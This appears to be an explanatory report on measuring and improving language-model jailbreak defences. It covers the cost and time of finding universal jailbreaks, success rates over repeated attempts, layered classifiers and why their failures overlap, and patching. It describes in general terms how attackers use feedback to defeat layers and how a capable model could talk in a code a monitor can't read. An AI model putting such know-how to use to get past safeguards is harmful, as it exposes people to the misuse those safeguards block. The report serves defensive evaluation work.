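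Stronger attacks don't correct every mistake in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same, but changed the text that filled one internal slot. Depending on that text, the defence had a statistically significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none. Testers should therefore check that a defence receives only the input it would receive in normal use.

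### What a successful attack costs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. But if every model has some jailbreak, a developer also needs to know how many attempts, or how much time or computing power, an attacker needs to succeed once. A patch that makes a jailbreak a hundred times harder to find could still prevent a lot of misuse.

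The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older one's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer one required a new jailbreak that took over seven hours to find, about 40 times as much effort. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

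Progress was much slower for some models and for other kinds of harm, partly because companies build some monitors for only one subject. More capable models were not reliably safer. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

Expert time measures how long a jailbreak takes to discover, and reusing one can take far less time. If 1,000 people share a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time works out to about 25 seconds per person. Discovery time also depends on who is searching, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

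Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They combined 67 published or newly written techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and counted how many were universal in at least one subject. They found 63 on Grok 4.5, which implies a cost of about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies about $278 each. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a minimum estimate of $14,000. Universal jailbreaks may still exist for these two models. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time.

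This estimate also covers only attacks that don't adapt to the model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 either, with random or expert-designed combinations. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request it tested. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, which may explain the difference. Or the model may still have been breakable by stronger attacks than Timm and colleagues' fixed combinations.

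### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. However, some requests are much harder to break than others. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models an attacker who keeps making random changes to a harmful request until one version works. Let q be the chance that an attempt at a particular request succeeds. The share of requests broken within N attempts is then approximately the average, over all requests, of

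1 − e^(−qN)

In Biroli's model, −ln q roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger μ makes the typical request harder to break, and a larger σ makes requests vary more. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, Biroli estimated μ at 4.40 and σ at 1.76, so the typical request breaks on about 1.2% of attempts. The formula then gives these results.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken (%) | Requests broken if all were equally hard (%) |
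|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 12 |
| 100 | 63 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 93 | over 99.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.6 | over 99.9 |

Easy requests break sooner than a request with the typical chance would, and hard ones last much longer. Because the formula depends only on q multiplied by N, a patch that cut every request's chance to a tenth would reduce the share broken within 1,000 attempts from 93% to 63%. An attacker could bring the share back to 93% by making 10,000 attempts. Testing with only a few attempts can therefore make a patch look much more protective than it would be against a persistent attacker.

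Earlier studies described the growth in success as a power law, and Biroli found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts. The model, fitted on up to 100 altered versions of each request, predicted success at 10,000. The tests, on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly added noise to the embeddings. An ordinary chatbot user can't do that, but random changes to a prompt's characters gave a similar pattern. Biroli set the noise level separately for each language model, so the estimates can't be used to rank them by safety. The theory doesn't cover attackers who learn from each failure, as AISI's experts do.

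### Combining several defences

Developers can make attacks harder by using several defences. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests and adds other safeguards. Fast classifiers pick out messages about biology or cybersecurity and pass them to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's activations as it writes and pauses the answer if they look suspicious. OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems and can ban them, so an attacker may not get 10,000 attempts.

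How much extra layers help depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose that each layer misses 10% of attacks.

| Attacks that get through (%) | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% of attacks beat every layer, and other failures are independent | 10 | 1.8 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Layers all fail on the same attacks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

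In the middle row, the fourth layer stops almost no additional attacks, because nearly all the remaining ones can beat every layer. An attacker who finds such an attack can keep using it, so even the 1.01% could be far too optimistic. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and found that adaptive attacks still got through. They concluded that stacking more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

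Feedback to attackers can also make layered defenses much weaker. Suppose one variation in ten gets past each of three independent layers. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt, and can fix that part without disturbing the rest, needs about 30. OpenAI gave outside testers this kind of feedback to help them find weaknesses. Four private companies still found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

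OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same inputs. That is sensible, but both might still fail on the same rare language. AISI describes a related problem in which a model's greater ability helps an attacker, because the two can communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't understand.

Developers can measure how much the layers' failures overlap by running every attack through all the layers, even after one has blocked it. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks but only 1% get past both, their failures look independent on that test. If 8% get past both, the second layer adds little. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that earlier comparisons, including one of nine defences against 19 attacks, agreed that no single defence was best but had not systematically tested combinations.

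### False refusals and computing costs

Independent failures are a drawback when layers wrongly block harmless requests, because fewer of their mistakes overlap. If three layers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block 1.5% if their mistakes never coincide, but only 0.5% if they always do. Layers that make different mistakes therefore reach a developer's limit on over-refusal sooner.

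The outside organisation SecureBio tested Astra and its safeguards together on biology requests. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The harmless requests came from a specialist biology test, so the increase in false refusals may be much smaller in ordinary conversations.

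The best-known filters of this kind are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, uses a language model to turn it into many examples, and trains classifiers on them to check users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in real use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power. The 4.4% comes from a fixed list of jailbreaks, not from adaptive attacks on each request.

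Every defence takes some computation. Fine-tuning needs more at the start but adds almost nothing to each answer, whereas filters and second opinions add work to every request, as Xu and colleagues point out. Checking in stages greatly reduces the computation that filters need. Suppose that a thorough check takes half as much computation as writing an answer. Running it on every request adds 50%. If a quick check takes 1% as much as an answer and sends 2% of requests on to the thorough one, the two checks together add only 2%. But an attack that the quick check misses never reaches the thorough one. OpenAI's fast classifiers reduce this risk by identifying only the subject of a message, which is probably harder to disguise from several classifiers than from one.

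### Repairing new weaknesses quickly

Even a well-layered system will probably need repairs. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should aim for resilience as well as robustness. By their definition, a resilient system keeps its protection against old attacks, has some protection against new ones, recovers quickly after a new attack appears, and stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Peng and colleagues' filter, which learned from one example of each jailbreak strategy, shows that recovery can be fast. A developer also has to check retention, meaning whether the old protection lasts, after each repair.

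OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models, and found no material loss of protection in Astra on those it tested. It also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that helped with writing exploits, and added defences against them. One measured part of this search took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used over 700,000 such hours to look for universal jailbreaks. To learn whether its patches had created the weaknesses it found, OpenAI would have to try the new jailbreaks on earlier checkpoints.

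A retest should also include altered versions of the jailbreak that prompted the repair. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording but not the underlying technique. The people who found a jailbreak are well placed to write these altered versions, but they need access to the repaired system. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

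Repairs are harder still for models whose weights are public. Anyone with a copy can switch off its outside filters and easily remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that other people already have.
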